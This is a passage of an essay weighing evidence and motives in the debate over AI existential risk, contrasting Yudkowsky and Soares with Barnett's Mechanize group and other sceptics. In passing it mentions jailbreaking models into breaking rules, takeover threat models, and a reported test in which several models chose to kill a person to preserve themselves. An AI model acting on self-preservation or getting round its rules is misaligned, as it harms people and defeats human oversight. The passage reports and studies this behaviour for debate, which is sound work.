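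Bensinger has given the kind of theoretical reason that Schindler asks for, so the question is whether evidence supports his view of training. Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on a comparison with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced creatures who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Machine learning experiments can help settle this disagreement.

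### What would change their minds

Some defenders of the later claim have named observations that would change their views. Vojta Kovarik, who strongly agrees that the problem was never about predicting human preferences, wrote that he would revise his view if developers could make language models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without relying on extra filters. This is a good test because other people could check whether developers had passed it. Yudkowsky's remark about machines that think in English suggests a second test, since he would presumably be more hopeful if a system's written reasoning proved essential to what it does.

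Barnett asked Soares for something humans can do that language models still won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to come up with the indirect methods later researchers devised, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. But he called this only tangentially a test of the relevant ability and denied that passing it would show the model could solve the problem. So he made a real prediction, but its failure would do little to undermine his conclusion.

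Critics have to answer the same question. Barnett offered to bet against anyone who thought that AI systems would soon be less reliable than people at telling good outcomes from bad. In November 2025, he and his colleagues wrote that people "rarely, if ever" catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that language models had become far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because developers found problems and patched them. Evidence from later systems can support or refute this. But if a critic treats every new failure as another problem to patch, that view also fits whatever happens. To rule something out, it would have to imply, for instance, that serious failures become rarer as systems become more capable.

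According to the book, even this would prove little, because a method that works while AI is weak must also work the first time AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such an abrupt change. Nobody can simply switch off Microsoft, they note, but it can't take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can still correct mistakes.

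### What the motives of each side add

Both sides have something to lose if they are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent much of their careers warning about AI. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they begin their essay by admitting that critics say their work "will destroy the world". Yudkowsky and Soares themselves hint at motive when they write that AI companies are "eager to put forward" the theory that it's easy to make AIs nice.

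The dates support the critics as much as they supported MIRI. Barnett made his argument about GPT-4 in 2023, and in an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* he listed the ideas that made him more optimistic about AI and less inclined to support heavy regulation. He co-founded Mechanize in 2025, so the company's interests can't explain why he first held these views, although they might make him slower to give them up.

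Readers can check what he and his colleagues say about genomes, and what Bensinger says about training, without knowing anyone's motives, which are at most a reason to check more carefully.

Motive matters more when a theorist asks readers to trust a probability estimate, which is closer to testimony than to argument. Quintin Pope, who also works on alignment, put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. If a theorist's reputation depends on one answer, readers who know this have some reason to defer less to that theorist's estimate, but not to adopt the opposite estimate, particularly from someone whose income depends on it.

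AI companies ask for more trust than essayists do, because they can run tests that outsiders can't repeat. If a company reports that its unreleased model behaved well, its interest in selling the model is a good reason for caution. But Anthropic also constructed the scenario, in the book's appendix, in which several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. A company that wants customers to trust its models has little commercial reason to invent such a result, though it may gain from looking candid.

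### Sceptics who revise their objections

Sceptics about AI risk change their arguments too. Bensinger's essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" was partly a reply to Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine too confused to see what we mean by "maximize human pleasure" would never become powerful. Loosemore later protested that readers had misunderstood him, and that he had meant it makes no sense to imagine a machine that can outwit humanity but cannot see the contradiction in making people happy by means they all reject. MIRI's writers also said they had been misunderstood, ten years later, and his defence should be checked in the same way as theirs, by comparing it with what he originally wrote.

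In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, December 2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treated alignment largely as a matter of getting machines to understand the intent behind our instructions. She thought this would require understanding intelligence itself. If language models now grasp intent fairly well, this premise needs revising as much as MIRI's forecast did. A sceptic who once said that machines are too stupid to be dangerous, and now says that they understand us too well to be dangerous, has reversed the argument but kept the conclusion. The new argument may still be good, and we can find out by asking what it predicts.

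Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three arguments that sceptics have made in the popular media. The best known, which they call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Even if this is true, it is a reason to discuss those harms instead, and the danger of extinction could still be real. A sceptic who turned to this argument after losing one about what machines can do would have changed the subject.

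### People who changed their conclusions

Some people have changed sides on AI risk, which would not happen if theorists always revised their arguments to protect their conclusions. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning possible, left Google in 2023 over the dangers of AI so that he could criticise it freely, as Swoboda and colleagues mention. Nielsen (2024) recalls working largely on AI from 2011 to 2015 and then beginning to doubt that this was wise. When Yudkowsky was young, he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, but he later decided that it might kill everyone.

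These people all became more worried, which fits the suspicion that people start worrying about AI more easily than they stop. But people also change their minds in the other direction, at least about their premises. One LessWrong member wrote in a later review of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that "we" had believed in 2007 that nobody could safely extract human values in a usable form, and had learned by 2023 that a language model can do it approximately. The reviewer thought that people had become defensive about this because it is hard to notice changing one's mind.

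People who stop worrying about AI risk may also be harder to notice. Suppose 100 people write about AI risk, and 30 of them stop believing in it and move on to other subjects. The remaining 70 will all have kept their conclusion through every change in the arguments, so a critic who reads only them will think that nobody gives it up. The same could happen among sceptics if those who become worried stop writing as sceptics.

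Someone could correct for this by listing everyone who took a public position on AI risk in 2015, on either side, and finding out what each of them thinks now, including those who no longer write about it. The survey should record which premises each person has given up and whether their confidence in the conclusion fell as a result. If worried people and sceptics were equally likely to drop a premise and keep their confidence, the habit would be no reason to distrust one side more than the other.
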